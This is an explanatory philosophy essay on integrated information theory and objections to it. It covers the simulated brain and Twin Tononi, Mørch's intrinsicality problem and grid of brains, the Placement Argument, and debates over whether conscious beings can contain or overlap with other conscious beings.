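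The published version of IIT 4.0 contains a simpler case. Three devices, each made of three units, count coins and open a gate after the eighth. They respond identically to every sequence of coins, and each cycles through eight internal states. They differ only in how their units affect one another. One has a Φ of 21.01, and another has the same φs but a Φ of only 3.64. The third has a φs of zero because one of its units sends signals to the other two but receives none, so the device breaks up into three complexes.

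This is a good counterexample to the idea that experience depends only on inputs, outputs and the order of a system's overall states, but not to organisational invariance, which concerns how each component depends on the others. The three devices differ in exactly that respect. The simulated brain brings IIT into more serious conflict with organisational invariance. Chalmers could treat each simulated neuron's place in the computer's memory as a component, since the contents of these places depend on one another in the way that the neurons' activities do. IIT's supporters reply that this dependence runs through a shared processor, and that the computer's real physical units are organised quite differently.

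Tononi and Koch compare the simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that such comparisons assume what they are supposed to show. A simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator does add, so whether a simulation preserves consciousness depends on which of the two consciousness is more like. IIT gives a reason to think it is more like the hurricane, but the comparison doesn't independently support IIT.

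### Twin Tononi

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses the replacement argument against Tononi, with Tononi as its subject. He imagines tiny robots replacing Tononi's neurons one at a time without his knowledge. Each robot relays signals to an external computer, which simulates the neuron. When two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, the connection between them moves too. Shanahan adds this detail because chips wired like neurons would keep the physical feedback loops that IIT requires. At the end, only the simulation is running, and Shanahan calls the resulting person Twin Tononi.

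Twin Tononi still lectures on IIT, insists that he is conscious and denies that a simulated brain could be. Then somebody shows him a scan revealing that his own brain is simulated. He could refuse to believe the scan, admit that he isn't conscious, or give up his view about simulations. Shanahan thinks he would give up his view, because he reasons like the original Tononi, who holds that his own consciousness is the one thing he can't doubt. The original Tononi would have to reply that his twin is wrong and feels nothing.

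Shanahan infers from IIT that consciousness would fade gradually during the replacement, but nobody has calculated this. He was also discussing an earlier version of the theory, in which one quantity both picked out the complex and measured its experience. With exclusion, the decline might well be uneven. As neurons moved to the computer, a smaller group of the remaining ones could come to have a higher φs than all of them together, and the boundary would then shrink all at once. In the network of five units, disabling a single unit removed most of Φ. A brain has so many neurons that most steps would presumably matter much less, but the theory doesn't guarantee a smooth decline.

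Next, Shanahan imagines that a switch can restore the biological neurons, updated with whatever the simulation has learned. Somebody torments Twin Tononi, switches him back, and tells the real Tononi that no one felt anything. Tononi could consistently reply that he now has false memories of pain, and that these are bad in themselves. So Shanahan offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memories erased before the switch. According to IIT, Tononi would get the money without anyone suffering, but Shanahan doubts that even the theory's most dedicated supporter would accept.

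Refusing the offer wouldn't show very much, because even someone who is 90 percent confident in IIT should turn down $10,000 for a one-in-ten chance of being tortured. The offer is a good test of whether anyone is certain of the theory, but people can have good reasons to believe a theory without being certain of it.

Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. He imagines a machine that calculates its own integrated information, and would correctly report that it wasn't conscious if somebody rebuilt it from digital parts. People don't find out that they are conscious this way. Tononi and his twin both say "I am conscious" through matching chains of cause and effect, and the amount of integrated information seems to play no part in either chain. Shanahan therefore doesn't see why Tononi is more entitled to the claim than his twin. He doesn't reject IIT entirely, and thinks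 its measure could be scientifically useful without the claim that it reveals what consciousness is.

Michael Cerullo similarly argues in *The Problem with Phi* (2015) that IIT is vulnerable to Chalmers's arguments about fading and dancing qualia because it isn't a form of computational functionalism.

### Doing without being

Tononi and Boly answer by distinguishing what a system does from what it is. A computer might soon do everything people do without experiencing anything, which they call "doing without being". Twin Tononi's words are something he does, so they are no evidence about what he is. They also argue that experience does play a part in what the original Tononi says. In their view, only what exists for itself can really cause anything, so a conscious person, rather than their neurons, causes their actions. The twin's words would then have a different cause from Tononi's, even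 though each step in the simulation matches a step in the brain.

This makes the position consistent but gives Tononi no way to find out which of the two he is. His best reply is that his certainty comes from having the experience, not from hearing himself report it. Albantakis and colleagues argue that doubting one's own experience is an experience, so anyone who has that doubt is right to dismiss it. Twin Tononi makes the same argument, but if IIT is right, he has neither the doubt nor the certainty.

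The reply doesn't work for someone like Joe, who is halfway through the replacement and still has some experience. IIT starts from what people can know about their own experience, but its axioms concern only the most general features of experience, so Joe's error need not be a special problem for IIT's supporters. He would be wrong about how bright the basketball uniforms looked, but still right that his faded view of the game exists, is specific, forms a whole, and has a border and a structure.

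That protects the axioms better than the evidence for the theory. To test IIT, researchers have to compare what happens in people's brains with what those people say they experience, and Joe's reports would mislead them. Tononi and Boly say that we have to validate the theory on ourselves first and then extend it to other beings by inference. This is reasonable if introspection works well in ordinary brains, and Schwitzgebel allows that it does for vivid experiences. But such tests couldn't check what IIT implies about a half-replaced brain.

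## Can a change elsewhere end a brain's consciousness?

If integrated information theory (IIT) is true, a system can stop being conscious without any change inside it, because the φs of a larger system that contains it rises above its own.

Mørch calls this the intrinsicality problem. IIT's supporters identify consciousness with having the most integrated information among overlapping systems. Having the most is an extrinsic property, whereas consciousness seems to be intrinsic, so it is hard to see how they could be the same. Many other philosophical objections are directed at the step from IIT's axioms to its postulates. Someone who accepted those objections could still believe the theory because of the experimental evidence. But if consciousness is intrinsic, no experiment could show that it is identical to something extrinsic.

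IIT's axiom of "intrinsicality" is only that an experience exists for whoever has it. Mørch points out that a thing can exist for itself and still depend on its surroundings. So IIT is consistent on this point, though it conflicts with what most people believe about consciousness.

### From two hemispheres to a trillion brains

Mørch's first example is a brain in which surgeons have cut the fibres between the hemispheres. She supposes that each hemisphere then has its own stream of experience, as some researchers believe. If the fibres healed, the φs of the whole brain would rise above that of each hemisphere, and one stream would replace the two. Each hemisphere would lose its own stream because of a change in the fibres, which are outside it.

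In practice, the healed fibres would carry signals that changed the activity of both hemispheres. But φs depends on what connections could do as well as on what they are doing. If the last few fibres healed when there were no signals for them to carry, every neuron would behave as before, and the two streams could still become one.

This may be acceptable, since the new experience presumably includes much of what the two old ones did. Mørch's other example, in which brains are connected in a grid, is harder to accept. In a grid, every element has the same few links to its neighbours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already complained, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, that IIT implies a simple error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than a person if it were large enough. Tononi accepted that a grid could be highly conscious. The region at the back of the cortex that he thinks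 supports human experience is largely grid-like.

Mørch starts with a grid of ten brains, which has far less integrated information than any one of them. Adding brains raises the grid's value very slowly, without changing any brain's own value. Since a grid can be any size, she thinks its value would eventually exceed each brain's, perhaps at around the trillionth brain. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each brain has a φs of 1,000 and adds one billionth to the grid's φs.

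| Brains in the grid | φs of each brain | φs of the grid | What is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999,999,999,999 | 1,000 | 999.999999999 | Each brain |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither (a tie) |
| 1,000,000,000,001 | 1,000 | 1,000.000000001 | The grid |

With exactly a trillion brains there is a tie, so the grid and the brains exclude each other. Adding one more brain makes the grid conscious. To skip the tie, suppose a single plug connects the last two brains. Plugging it in makes almost a trillion people lose consciousness, and unplugging it lets them regain it. Doing this every second would make their consciousness flicker.

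Most of the brains would behave as they would have anyway. Imagine them in a square with a million on each side, each taking a tenth of a second to respond to its neighbours. A disturbance starting at one edge would take more than a day to reach the opposite edge. Until then, the people at the opposite edge would have the same thoughts and say the same things whether the plug was in or out.

Fallon and Blackmon (2021), in *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution*, raise the same issue with a change one light second away from a conscious system. Under IIT, the system would lose consciousness a second before any physical effect of the change could reach it. They don't conclude that IIT is false, but they think its supporters should explain how this is possible.

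Mørch replies that people may be confusing causal dependence with constitutive dependence. Action at a distance is strange because one thing causes a change in another without anything passing between them. But nobody finds it strange that being the tallest person in a room depends on who is standing at the far end. Someone who accepts that consciousness depends constitutively on its surroundings shouldn't care how far away those surroundings are.

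This deals with the distance but not the timing. In relativity, observers moving relative to one another can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If Socrates dies a light second away from Xanthippe, there is no single correct answer to exactly when she becomes a widow, and that doesn't matter. But a headache presumably stops at a particular point in the sufferer's day, so anyone who thinks a distant plug can stop it has to say at which point.

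### Noise

Tononi told Mørch that once a grid with any randomness in its connections reaches a certain size, adding elements no longer increases its integrated information. Real connections are always somewhat noisy, so perhaps no grid of brains could have more integrated information than the individual brains in it.

Mørch answers that a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, even if nobody could build one, and that a claim about what consciousness is should hold in every possible case. Mørch also argues that the elements don't have to be brains, since a noisy grid could still overtake simpler conscious elements with much less integrated information than a brain.

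Her second answer is better. Tononi's supporters could reply to the first that they are interested in actual physical systems. But IIT attributes a little experience to very simple things, many of which are parts of larger systems.

The grid also calls for caution because Mørch was discussing an earlier version of IIT. In the current version, a bigger network doesn't always have a higher φs, as the ring of copying units illustrates. So the grid of brains is an illustration, not a result anyone has calculated. The problem it illustrates remains in the current version, because exclusion still works by comparison.

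### What consciousness would do

In 2014, Schwitzgebel objected that the exclusion postulate would make consciousness nearly irrelevant to behaviour. In the grid case, for example, the people on the far side still complain about their headaches and make plans for the evening when the plug is in, but none of them feels anything.

One of Schwitzgebel's examples is an election with so many voters and ballot questions that the electorate has more integrated information than any voter. Everyone who had voted would then lose consciousness. This example doesn't quite work, at least with the current measure. If votes go into a count and nothing comes back to the voters until it is over, influence runs in only one direction, and such a system has a φs of zero. A discussion in which everybody kept influencing everybody else would be a better candidate.

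The case of the people in the grid may seem similar to that of the man who doesn't notice his apple changing colour, but it is less strange in one respect. The man is conscious the whole time and is wrong about what he is experiencing. The people on the far side of the plug experience nothing while it is in, so they have no current experience to be wrong about. After somebody pulls it out, they seem to remember a second of ordinary life that they didn't experience, so they are wrong only about the past.

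The plug case is stranger in another respect. The switch in Chalmers's example replaces part of the man's brain, so someone who believes that neurons matter can say that it changed something relevant. The plug changes nothing in the brains on the far side, which produce the same words through the same neural events.

Tononi could answer that the causes of those words have changed. He holds that only what exists for itself really causes anything, so while the plug is in, the grid makes people complain about their headaches. This is consistent with the rest of his theory, but it means that a new cause takes over in almost a trillion brains at once and has exactly the effects that the old ones would have had. Tononi would then seem to concede Schwitzgebel's point, since whether a particular person is conscious would make no difference to what that person does. The word "nearly" is still fair,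 because IIT ties consciousness to how a brain's parts affect one another, and that usually makes a big difference to behaviour.

### The Placement Argument

The grid involves one system at two different times. One can also compare two systems at the same time. Fallon and Blackmon do this with what they call the Placement Argument, which uses one of Tononi's own examples:

1. Three logic gates, A, B and C, form a complex, so ABC is conscious.
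2. The pair AB overlaps with ABC, so by the exclusion postulate AB isn't conscious.
3. Somebody builds AB\*, an exact physical duplicate of AB. In place of C, it has simple, independent devices that send it the signals C would have sent. They work like the pins on the cylinder of a music box.
4. No system that overlaps with AB\* has more integrated information, so AB\* is conscious.
5. AB and AB\* are physical duplicates that go through the same states, yet only one of them is conscious. So consciousness isn't intrinsic.

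This has the same structure as Sider's example of Mary and Martha-minus, with a gate in place of the finger. The music box plays the same role as the impulse cartridges in Zuboff's story of the young man. There, replacing one half of the brain with a recording seemed likely to take experience away from the other half, but here the recording gives the pair an experience it would otherwise lack.

AB is therefore a zombie. Philosophers usually claim only that zombies are conceivable, and many doubt even that. If the Placement Argument works, IIT implies that there are probably actual zombies, because it attributes consciousness to very simple systems, and some of these are likely to have duplicates inside larger ones. IIT's supporters had already accepted "zombies", but only ones that respond like conscious systems and differ from them inside.

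*Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* (Blackmon, 2021) applies the argument to people. Neuroscientists could build the conscious part of someone's brain into a larger system with more integrated information. According to the argument, the person would become a zombie, with no consciousness, even though that part of the brain went through the same states as it would have if left alone.

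He also draws a consequence about self-knowledge. If a woman knows that IIT is true and that she is conscious, she can infer, without observing her surroundings, that no larger system containing the conscious part of her brain, however far it extends, has more integrated information than that part does. Learning about one's surroundings from one's own condition is not odd in itself. Someone who is breathing comfortably can infer that there is oxygen in the room. But that person would gasp if there were no oxygen, whereas the woman's duplicate inside a larger system with more integrated information reasons exactly as she does and reaches a false conclusion.

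### Denying that the part exists

Fallon and Blackmon think IIT's supporters can defend the theory by denying that AB exists. By IIT's principle of maximal existence, ABC exists and AB doesn't. If AB doesn't exist, AB\* has no unconscious duplicate. Tononi and his colleague Matteo Grasso confirmed to Fallon and Blackmon in 2021 that they would deny that the two pairs are duplicates.

The defence needs an account of existence that excludes AB. Tononi has written that to exist, a thing must be able to make a difference to something, and something must be able to make a difference to it. Fallon and Blackmon consider two readings of this. On the first, a thing must have something else to interact with. This doesn't obviously exclude AB, which can interact with C, so Tononi would have to add that only ABC as a whole really exercises any causal power. The bigger problem is that the universe wouldn't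 exist, because it has nothing outside it to interact with. On the second reading, a thing needs only the capacity to interact, whether or not anything else is around. The universe would then exist, but so would AB, which also has this capacity, and AB would still be a zombie.

Fallon and Blackmon suggest that Tononi could escape by saying that the universe exists only extrinsically, for the conscious beings who observe it. His writings support this. He says, for example, that a light bulb exists extrinsically and an experience exists intrinsically. On this view, only conscious beings exist in the full sense, and stars, screwdrivers and empty space exist in a lesser sense that depends on those beings. Fallon and Blackmon call this a scientific counter-revolution, because science since Galileo has mostly tried to describe the world without mentioning anyone's experience of it.

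Even if one accepts all this, the original problem may remain. Whether AB exists then depends on what it is attached to. If an engineer swapped C for the music box, AB would come into existence. Fallon and Blackmon note that one could therefore run the Placement Argument again and conclude that existence isn't intrinsic. The people in the grid would be no better off, since the plug would end their existence as well as their consciousness.

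If AB doesn't exist, then by the same reasoning neither does the left hemisphere of a healthy, awake person, yet surgeons can operate on it. Fallon and Blackmon suggest that when IIT's supporters deny that something exists, they may only mean that it lacks a certain kind of causal importance. This is easier to believe, but if they mean that, AB does exist in the ordinary sense and is an unconscious duplicate of AB\*.

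### The intrinsicality problem 2.0

Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2024), in *Only consciousness truly exists?*, argue that the view that only conscious systems truly exist makes the intrinsicality problem worse, because whether a conscious system goes on existing can then depend on things that don't truly exist. They call this version the "intrinsicality problem 2.0".

Cea and colleagues calculated an example with three units, using the current version of IIT. Unit A has two-way connections of equal strength to B and to C, and B also has a weak connection to itself. At first, A and B are on and C is off. The pair AB has a higher φs (0.32) than the pair AC (0.28), so AB is conscious according to the theory. C has a φs of zero by itself, so the theory says it doesn't truly exist. If somebody then turns C on and gives it a connection to itself, the φs of AC rises to 0.30 and that of AB falls to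 0.29. AC becomes conscious and AB stops being conscious, although nobody has touched A or B. Cea and colleagues ask how a change to something that exists only in an experimenter's mind could end a conscious being.

AB loses to AC because its own φs falls from 0.32 to 0.29, even though its units and their connections to each other are the same as before. If its φs had stayed at 0.32, AB would still be ahead. The current state of the units outside a system can therefore affect its φs, which the grid doesn't show. In IIT, then, consciousness can depend on the surroundings in two ways, through the comparison between systems and through the value of φs itself. Tononi has acknowledged the second.

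Cea and colleagues consider two replies. One is that treating C as a unit is only a convenience for researchers doing the calculation and has no bearing on what exists. They answer that changing C still determines which conscious being exists, so the change can't be just a matter of calculation.

The other reply is that C does exist, as a collection of tiny complexes. Tononi describes an unconscious body as an aggregate of much smaller things that exist for themselves. Changing C would then change real things. Cea and colleagues object that the smallest of these would have no parts, and that one can't measure integrated information without dividing a system into parts. It isn't clear how strong this objection is, because IIT's supporters have published a calculation in which a single unit is a complex by itself. Even if the reply works, it only removes what the new version added, and AB still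 loses consciousness because of a change outside it.

### Three claims that can't all be true

So far this looks like a problem created by one unusual rule. Mørch argues that nearly every theory of consciousness has a problem of the same kind, because these three claims are inconsistent with any plausible one:

1. Consciousness is intrinsic.
2. Conscious systems don't overlap with other conscious systems.
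3. Consciousness is constituted by more basic properties, such as the activity of neurons.

According to global workspace theory, the set of neurons that makes information widely available in someone's brain is a global workspace. The same set without one neuron is almost certainly a slightly smaller global workspace. If being a global workspace is all there is to being conscious, then both sets are conscious, and so are an enormous number of others, which contradicts the second claim. A supporter of the theory could say that only the largest workspace counts. But this reply contradicts the first claim, because whether a workspace is the largest depends on whether more neurons are attached to it, just as being a house depends in Sider's example on whether there is another window.

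Mørch reaches the same result for a very different theory, Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's view that consciousness comes from coordinated quantum events in tiny structures inside neurons. Adding one event to a coordinated set, or removing one, would usually leave another coordinated set.

She doesn't discuss Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, but the reasoning applies to it too. On this theory, visual experience arises when signals loop back from later visual areas to earlier ones. A network of loops that loses one neuron still contains loops. So either one head contains many overlapping visual experiences, or a rule picks out the largest network.

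A theory could avoid the three-way conflict by tying consciousness to some exact amount, such as a workspace with a particular number of neurons. This is implausible, because brains differ and each brain changes all the time. A theory could also limit consciousness to the smallest workspaces, meaning those with no smaller workspace inside them. Whether a set of neurons has a workspace inside it is intrinsic to that set. Mørch objects that a child's consciousness grows as its brain does, but the smallest workspace wouldn't grow with it. The smallest workspaces might also overlap, because two sets of neurons can share members without either being inside the other.

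Merricks presented the full conflict in 1998. His version was about whole people and people minus a finger, whereas Mørch's is about the brain systems that scientific theories identify with consciousness. He took the first two claims to be obvious and gave up something close to the third, concluding that the arrangement of a thing's atoms doesn't determine whether it is conscious.

### What each way out costs

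Anyone who gives up the first claim has to accept that a plug on the far side of a grid can end someone's experience. For those who accept this, IIT has an advantage over its rivals, because φs is a precise quantity and one system usually has the highest value. Nobody has said exactly what counts as a global workspace, so it is much less clear which of several slightly different sets of neurons is the largest one. But systems can also tie on φs. Either the tied systems are all conscious, in which case some conscious systems overlap after all, or an extra rule is needed. Mørch thinks such rules look arbitrary. If the rule excludes every tied system, a series of ties could in principle remove all the larger experiences in a brain and leave only the most minute ones.

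Giving up the second claim means accepting that a person's head contains a vast number of conscious beings. IIT would have to drop the exclusion postulate, and then social groups and the solar system would also be conscious if they have any integrated information. IIT would also lose its explanation of dreamless sleep, since a sleeping brain still has some integrated information. Mørch suggests that people might be dimly conscious all night and not remember it, though she admits this may seem ad hoc.

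For IIT, accepting these consequences still wouldn't make consciousness intrinsic, because φs itself depends partly on the state of things outside the system. Fallon and Blackmon compare this with weight, which is extrinsic but depends partly on an object's mass. Perhaps integrated information also depends partly on some quantity that belongs to the system alone. Until someone finds such a quantity, anyone who wants consciousness to be intrinsic and doesn't mind overlap has a reason to prefer global workspace theory, which doesn't obviously have this second problem.

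Mørch thinks IIT's supporters should give up the third claim. The simplest way to do so is to say that having the most integrated information causes consciousness rather than being identical to it, since an extrinsic property can cause an intrinsic one. But physical events already seem to have sufficient physical causes, so an experience separate from the brain would have no effects, and a headache would never make anyone take an aspirin.

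Her own proposal tries to avoid this. It starts from Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only what matter does, and that consciousness or something like it is what matter is in itself. Each particle in a brain has its own minute experience, or something from which experience can arise. When a system comes to have the most integrated information, these fuse into one experience and no longer exist separately. The new experience takes over their role as the inner nature of the same physical activity, so it has a causal role and the physics stays the same.

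This view requires a fundamental law of nature about when experiences fuse, which no physical measurement could detect, and Mørch admits that this is inelegant. The view also implies that experience, or its raw material, is everywhere. That would put off most supporters of global workspace theory, but IIT already implies that very simple things have some experience. IIT also provides a simple candidate for the law, that fusion happens wherever a system has the most integrated information. So Mørch thinks the view has fewer drawbacks when combined with IIT than with other theories.

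Blackmon objects that it doesn't make consciousness intrinsic, because AB and AB\* are still physical duplicates and only one of them is conscious. Mørch could reply that they aren't complete duplicates. On her view, AB\* has a fused experience as its inner nature, while AB has only a share in a larger one. Consciousness is then intrinsic in her sense, even though two physically identical things can differ in whether they are conscious.

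That reply saves the definition, but the people in the grid still lose consciousness when somebody pushes in the plug, as their experiences fuse into the grid's. This change is now an effect of pushing in the plug, so the comparison with the tallest person in the room no longer shows that the distance is harmless. Mørch concedes in a footnote that her view may require causes that act at a distance, and that this is harder to dismiss than non-causal dependence at a distance. Losing consciousness would again be like suffocating, except that the cause could be a thousand kilometres away.

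The fusion view therefore offers little to someone who can't believe that a distant plug could end a headache, as long as the law of fusion compares systems with one another. If conscious systems can overlap, that comparison is unnecessary. The grid could then have its own experience, if it has any, while every person in it kept theirs.

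## Can one conscious being contain another?

If conscious systems can overlap, a person could join a larger conscious system and keep her own experience. Plugging the last brain into Mørch's grid might then give the grid an experience without ending anyone else's. IIT's exclusion postulate doesn't allow such overlap. It is an anti-nesting principle, meaning it rules out conscious beings that have other conscious beings as parts. Philosophers proposed such principles long before IIT.

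### Swarms, nations and very small people

In an early statement of functionalism in 1967, Hilary Putnam tried to define pain in terms of functional organisation. He added the condition that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that separately meet the same definition. According to Roelofs's *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, Putnam wanted to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single being that feels pain. Putnam didn't explain why a swarm couldn't feel pain.

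Putnam's condition would also rule out pain in Ned Block's population of China, because the people who act as its neurons are conscious. But Block pointed out in 1978 that the condition, read literally, implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites feel no pain.

A functionalist could restrict the ban to conscious parts that help make the whole conscious. Block also had an example against this restricted ban, in which people far smaller than electrons build spaceships the size of elementary particles and fly them so that they behave exactly like ordinary matter. A visitor to their part of the universe eats the local food and breathes the local air until her whole body, including her brain, consists of these spaceships. Her neurons fire as they always did, so it is hard to believe that the pilots have ended her experience.

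Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, describes a simpler version in which tiny conscious organisms enter someone's brain and decide to do the work of some of the neurons. Under Putnam's condition, even one such organism would make the person unconscious, although her brain and behaviour would stay the same.

The country in Kammerer's title comes from Schwitzgebel (2012), *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialists usually think that rabbits are conscious and that intelligent aliens would be too. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists should say the same of the United States, considered as a physical thing with people among its parts, because it processes a great deal of information, monitors itself and pursues goals. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle*, describes two ways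 for a materialist to resist this conclusion. One is to find a structural feature that consciousness requires and that people have but groups lack. The other is to hold that no conscious being can contain another, even when a group has every feature that would otherwise be enough for consciousness.

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent*, accepts that companies, courts and states can have beliefs and goals, and that they can be aware of facts in the sense of being able to use them. But he tentatively concludes that a typical organisation has no experience, because he thinks it has little integrated information. His estimate is informal, and it doesn't quite remove the need for a rule against one conscious being containing another. In IIT, a system with a little integrated information still has a little experience, unless the exclusion postulate rules it out.

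Schwitzgebel's main example against the claim that a conscious being can never contain another is the Antarean antheads, imaginary aliens that look like woolly mammoths. They behave much like people but think about ten times more slowly. Instead of neurons, their heads and humps contain ten million insects, each with its own senses and nervous system. Roelofs finds the example very convincing. Humans who had enjoyed talking with the antheads would be unreasonable to decide that the antheads felt nothing as soon as they learned about the insects.

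Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, argues that a ban on conscious beings containing other conscious beings replaces one set of strange consequences with another. The ban also conflicts with the widely accepted idea that two beings broadly alike in behaviour, sophistication and evolutionary history are either both conscious or both not conscious.

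The main reason for denying that one conscious being can contain another is that group experience seems absurd, but evidence on how many people share this reaction is mixed. List cites a study by Knobe and Prinz, whose participants were much less willing to attribute feelings than intentions to groups. He also cites work by Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian suggesting that the reaction depends partly on culture.

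### Kammerer's narrower ban

Kammerer wants to deny that the United States is conscious without denying that antheads are. His "Sophisticated Anti-Nesting Principle" applies to any whole whose functional organisation would normally be enough for a particular conscious state. The whole lacks that state if at least one of its parts plays a role in its organisation that meets both of these conditions:

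1. To play the role, the part must have conscious mental states, such as beliefs, desires or experiences, that represent the whole. They may represent what the whole is, what it does or what it should do.
2. If no part played a role of this kind, the whole would no longer have that organisation, or any other organisation sufficient for the same conscious state.

Roughly, a group isn't conscious if it seems conscious only because its members think about it. The antheads' insects don't think about the anthead, and ordinary neurons could do their work. Americans do think about the United States, and Kammerer argues that a country whose inhabitants didn't know they formed a group couldn't behave in the complex ways that make a country seem conscious.

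The principle applies to one conscious state at a time. Suppose clever organisms in a woman's brain make her talk about a theorem too difficult for any human. She would still be conscious and would hear herself talking. But if the organisms had to keep intervening, Kammerer says, she would have no conscious thoughts about the theorem. If they rewired her brain once and she could then discuss the theorem without them, the thoughts would be her own, and the organisms would be like surgeons who had operated on her rather than part of how her mind works.

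Kammerer justifies the principle with Occam's razor, the rule that we shouldn't suppose there are more things than we need. We don't attribute feelings to a puppet, because the puppeteer's mind explains what the puppet does. Kammerer thinks the minds of Americans likewise explain what the United States does.

### Leo and the video feeds

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious*, says he hasn't seen a better defence of an anti-nesting principle than Kammerer's, but he isn't persuaded. His first concern is that Kammerer's principle still allows a group to be conscious if its members don't know about it. He mostly cares whether any real or easily arranged group is conscious, and he chose the United States only as the most plausible case. Even the United States might escape Kammerer's ban, because people thinking about "the United States" may have in mind a government,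 a nation or a territory. Schwitzgebel means a physical thing that includes the residents, their computers and perhaps the roads, but not the land.

His second concern is that a member's private motives could switch a group's experience on and off. Leo belongs to a conscious group and manages the video feeds through which it sees part of an ocean trench:

- On Monday, he knows nothing about the group and just does his job.
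- On Tuesday, he learns about the group but carries on as before. He doesn't need the knowledge to do his job, so the group still sees the trench.
- On Wednesday, he is depressed and almost stops. He continues only because he feels an obligation to the group. He now has to think about the group in order to do his job, so the group no longer has a visual experience of the trench.
- On Thursday, he feels better and no longer needs the thought, so the experience returns.

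The feeds are the same all week, and the group does and reports the same things. Yet its experience flickers because of Leo's mood, which affects nothing else in the group and so has no effect on how the group works as a whole. Unlike the plug in Mørch's grid, Leo is part of the system whose experience changes, so the example doesn't make consciousness depend on the system's surroundings.

Kammerer could reply that a machine could manage the feeds, so the group never needs anyone to think about it. Schwitzgebel answers that if "need" is this demanding, perhaps no group ever meets the conditions. On Kammerer's own view, something can do everything a person does without being conscious, if smaller conscious beings operate it from inside by thinking about it. If unconscious things of this kind replaced everyone in the United States, the country would carry on as usual, so it doesn't strictly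 need inhabitants who consciously think about it. Kammerer has to set the standard somewhere between these extremes, and wherever he sets it, someone could probably construct another case like Leo's.

Schwitzgebel's third concern is with Kammerer's appeal to simplicity. If the minds of citizens make the mind of a country unnecessary, the activity of cells might make the minds of citizens unnecessary too. Explanations in terms of a group are also often simpler. For example, an army lands at a certain beach because that beach offers the clearest route to the capital. Explaining the landing through the motives of every general, sergeant and private would be far more complicated.

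Roelofs makes a similar objection to Tononi's appeal to Occam's razor. Four legs with a tabletop attached make a table, and only a few philosophers, such as Merricks, think we should deny that the table exists in order to keep the number of things down. Recognising a whole isn't like supposing that there is an additional object somewhere else in the room. This reply works well for tables but less well for experience, because it is much less obvious that conscious people in the right arrangement make another conscious being than that legs and a top make a table. Simplicity therefore gives some reason to doubt that groups are conscious, but no reason to think that they couldn't be.

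Tononi also argues from introspection. However hard he tries, he can't become conscious of what happens in the parts of his brain that work out the grammar of a sentence. Roelofs answers that those parts might have experiences that Tononi can't access. A person with a sentient parasite has a conscious part but doesn't feel what the parasite feels. So a conscious being could contain another without the two sharing any experiences. Roelofs thinks people are really troubled by a different idea, that one mind could consist entirely of other minds, and defends that idea too.

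### A brain minus one neuron

In these examples, a whole overlaps with much smaller parts. Overlap is harder to avoid between a brain and the slightly smaller systems that include almost all of it. In 1980, the philosopher Peter Unger called this kind of difficulty "the problem of the many". A cloud without one of its droplets would still be a cloud, and so would the cloud without a different droplet, so there seem to be a great many clouds wherever we see one.

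In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger considers the possibility that, although he appears to be alone in his chair, many billions of overlapping brains are there, each equally able to support a thinking being. They may all support the same self, or each may support a different one, in which case billions of beings are having experiences in the chair. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, accepts that if minds depend only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, typical brains host many minds at once.

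Suppose a brain has just 100 neurons that could be missing, in any combination, without making the rest unconscious. Including or leaving out each one gives 2<sup>100</sup> different systems, which is more than 10<sup>30</sup>.

Some philosophers think overlapping minds would lead to moral absurdities. *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap* (Mørch, 2025) describes Jonathan Simon's argument that people with more neurons would contain more overlapping minds and would therefore matter more. In the example above, one more spare neuron would double the number of minds. Merricks had argued that if people could overlap, every haircut would be a murder, because some of the overlapping people would include the hair being cut.

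Roelofs and Jeff Sebo (2024) suggest that what matters morally may be how many experiences there are, not how many subjects have them. Mørch thinks this answer may well work. If a brain and its slightly smaller parts share one headache, there is only one headache to relieve, however many minds have it. A haircut doesn't end any experience either. Bostrom's case of two separate brains in identical states is different, because he argues that those brains have two experiences.

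Counting experiences seems wrong, however, when two people share very little. Suppose a device makes two patients feel one and the same toothache while the rest of their minds stay separate. A dentist who can relieve only one pain should presumably choose the shared one over a toothache that only one person has. Roelofs and Sebo explain this by saying that a pain is bad largely because of how it affects the rest of someone's mental life. The shared toothache affects two largely separate mental lives. A brain and the same brain minus one neuron have almost all of their mental life in common, so there is little reason to count their shared pain twice.

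This explanation greatly weakens Simon's argument. Roelofs goes further in *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2024), arguing that many overlapping minds are no more problematic than many overlapping physical objects. A theory that implies each person contains trillions of minds might still be false, but that implication alone wouldn't refute it.

Another problem, which Roelofs discusses in *Combining Minds*, concerns self-knowledge. Large parts of a person's brain would be able to think about themselves. When a woman thinks "I am the whole person", a system that lacks one of her neurons presumably has the same thought and is wrong. She seems unable to tell which of them she is. But if the two share nearly all their experiences, a mistake about one neuron doesn't matter much to either.

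### A fence inside a fence

IIT's supporters claim to derive exclusion from the definite border of every experience, so it isn't enough for them to show that overlap would be odd. Chalmers and Mørch both object that a definite border doesn't prevent overlap. A fenced garden can contain a vegetable patch with its own fence. If IIT's supporters are right about experience, it can't be vague which units belong to a conscious system, but one conscious system could still lie inside another as long as each had a definite border.

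Pierfrancesco Basile argues differently, starting from how experiences affect one another. He thinks that coffee tastes slightly different in Naples than in Edinburgh, because everything else the drinker is experiencing affects the taste. If two overlapping subjects shared the taste of some coffee but differed in their other experiences, the coffee would taste different to each. Since a taste is just what it is like to have it, there would be two tastes rather than one that they share. Mørch calls this a powerful argument but doubts that experience is always this holistic. She adds that even if it is, Roelofs and Philip Goff have a reply. Something that only the larger subject experiences might still affect how the coffee tastes to the smaller one, so it could taste the same to both.

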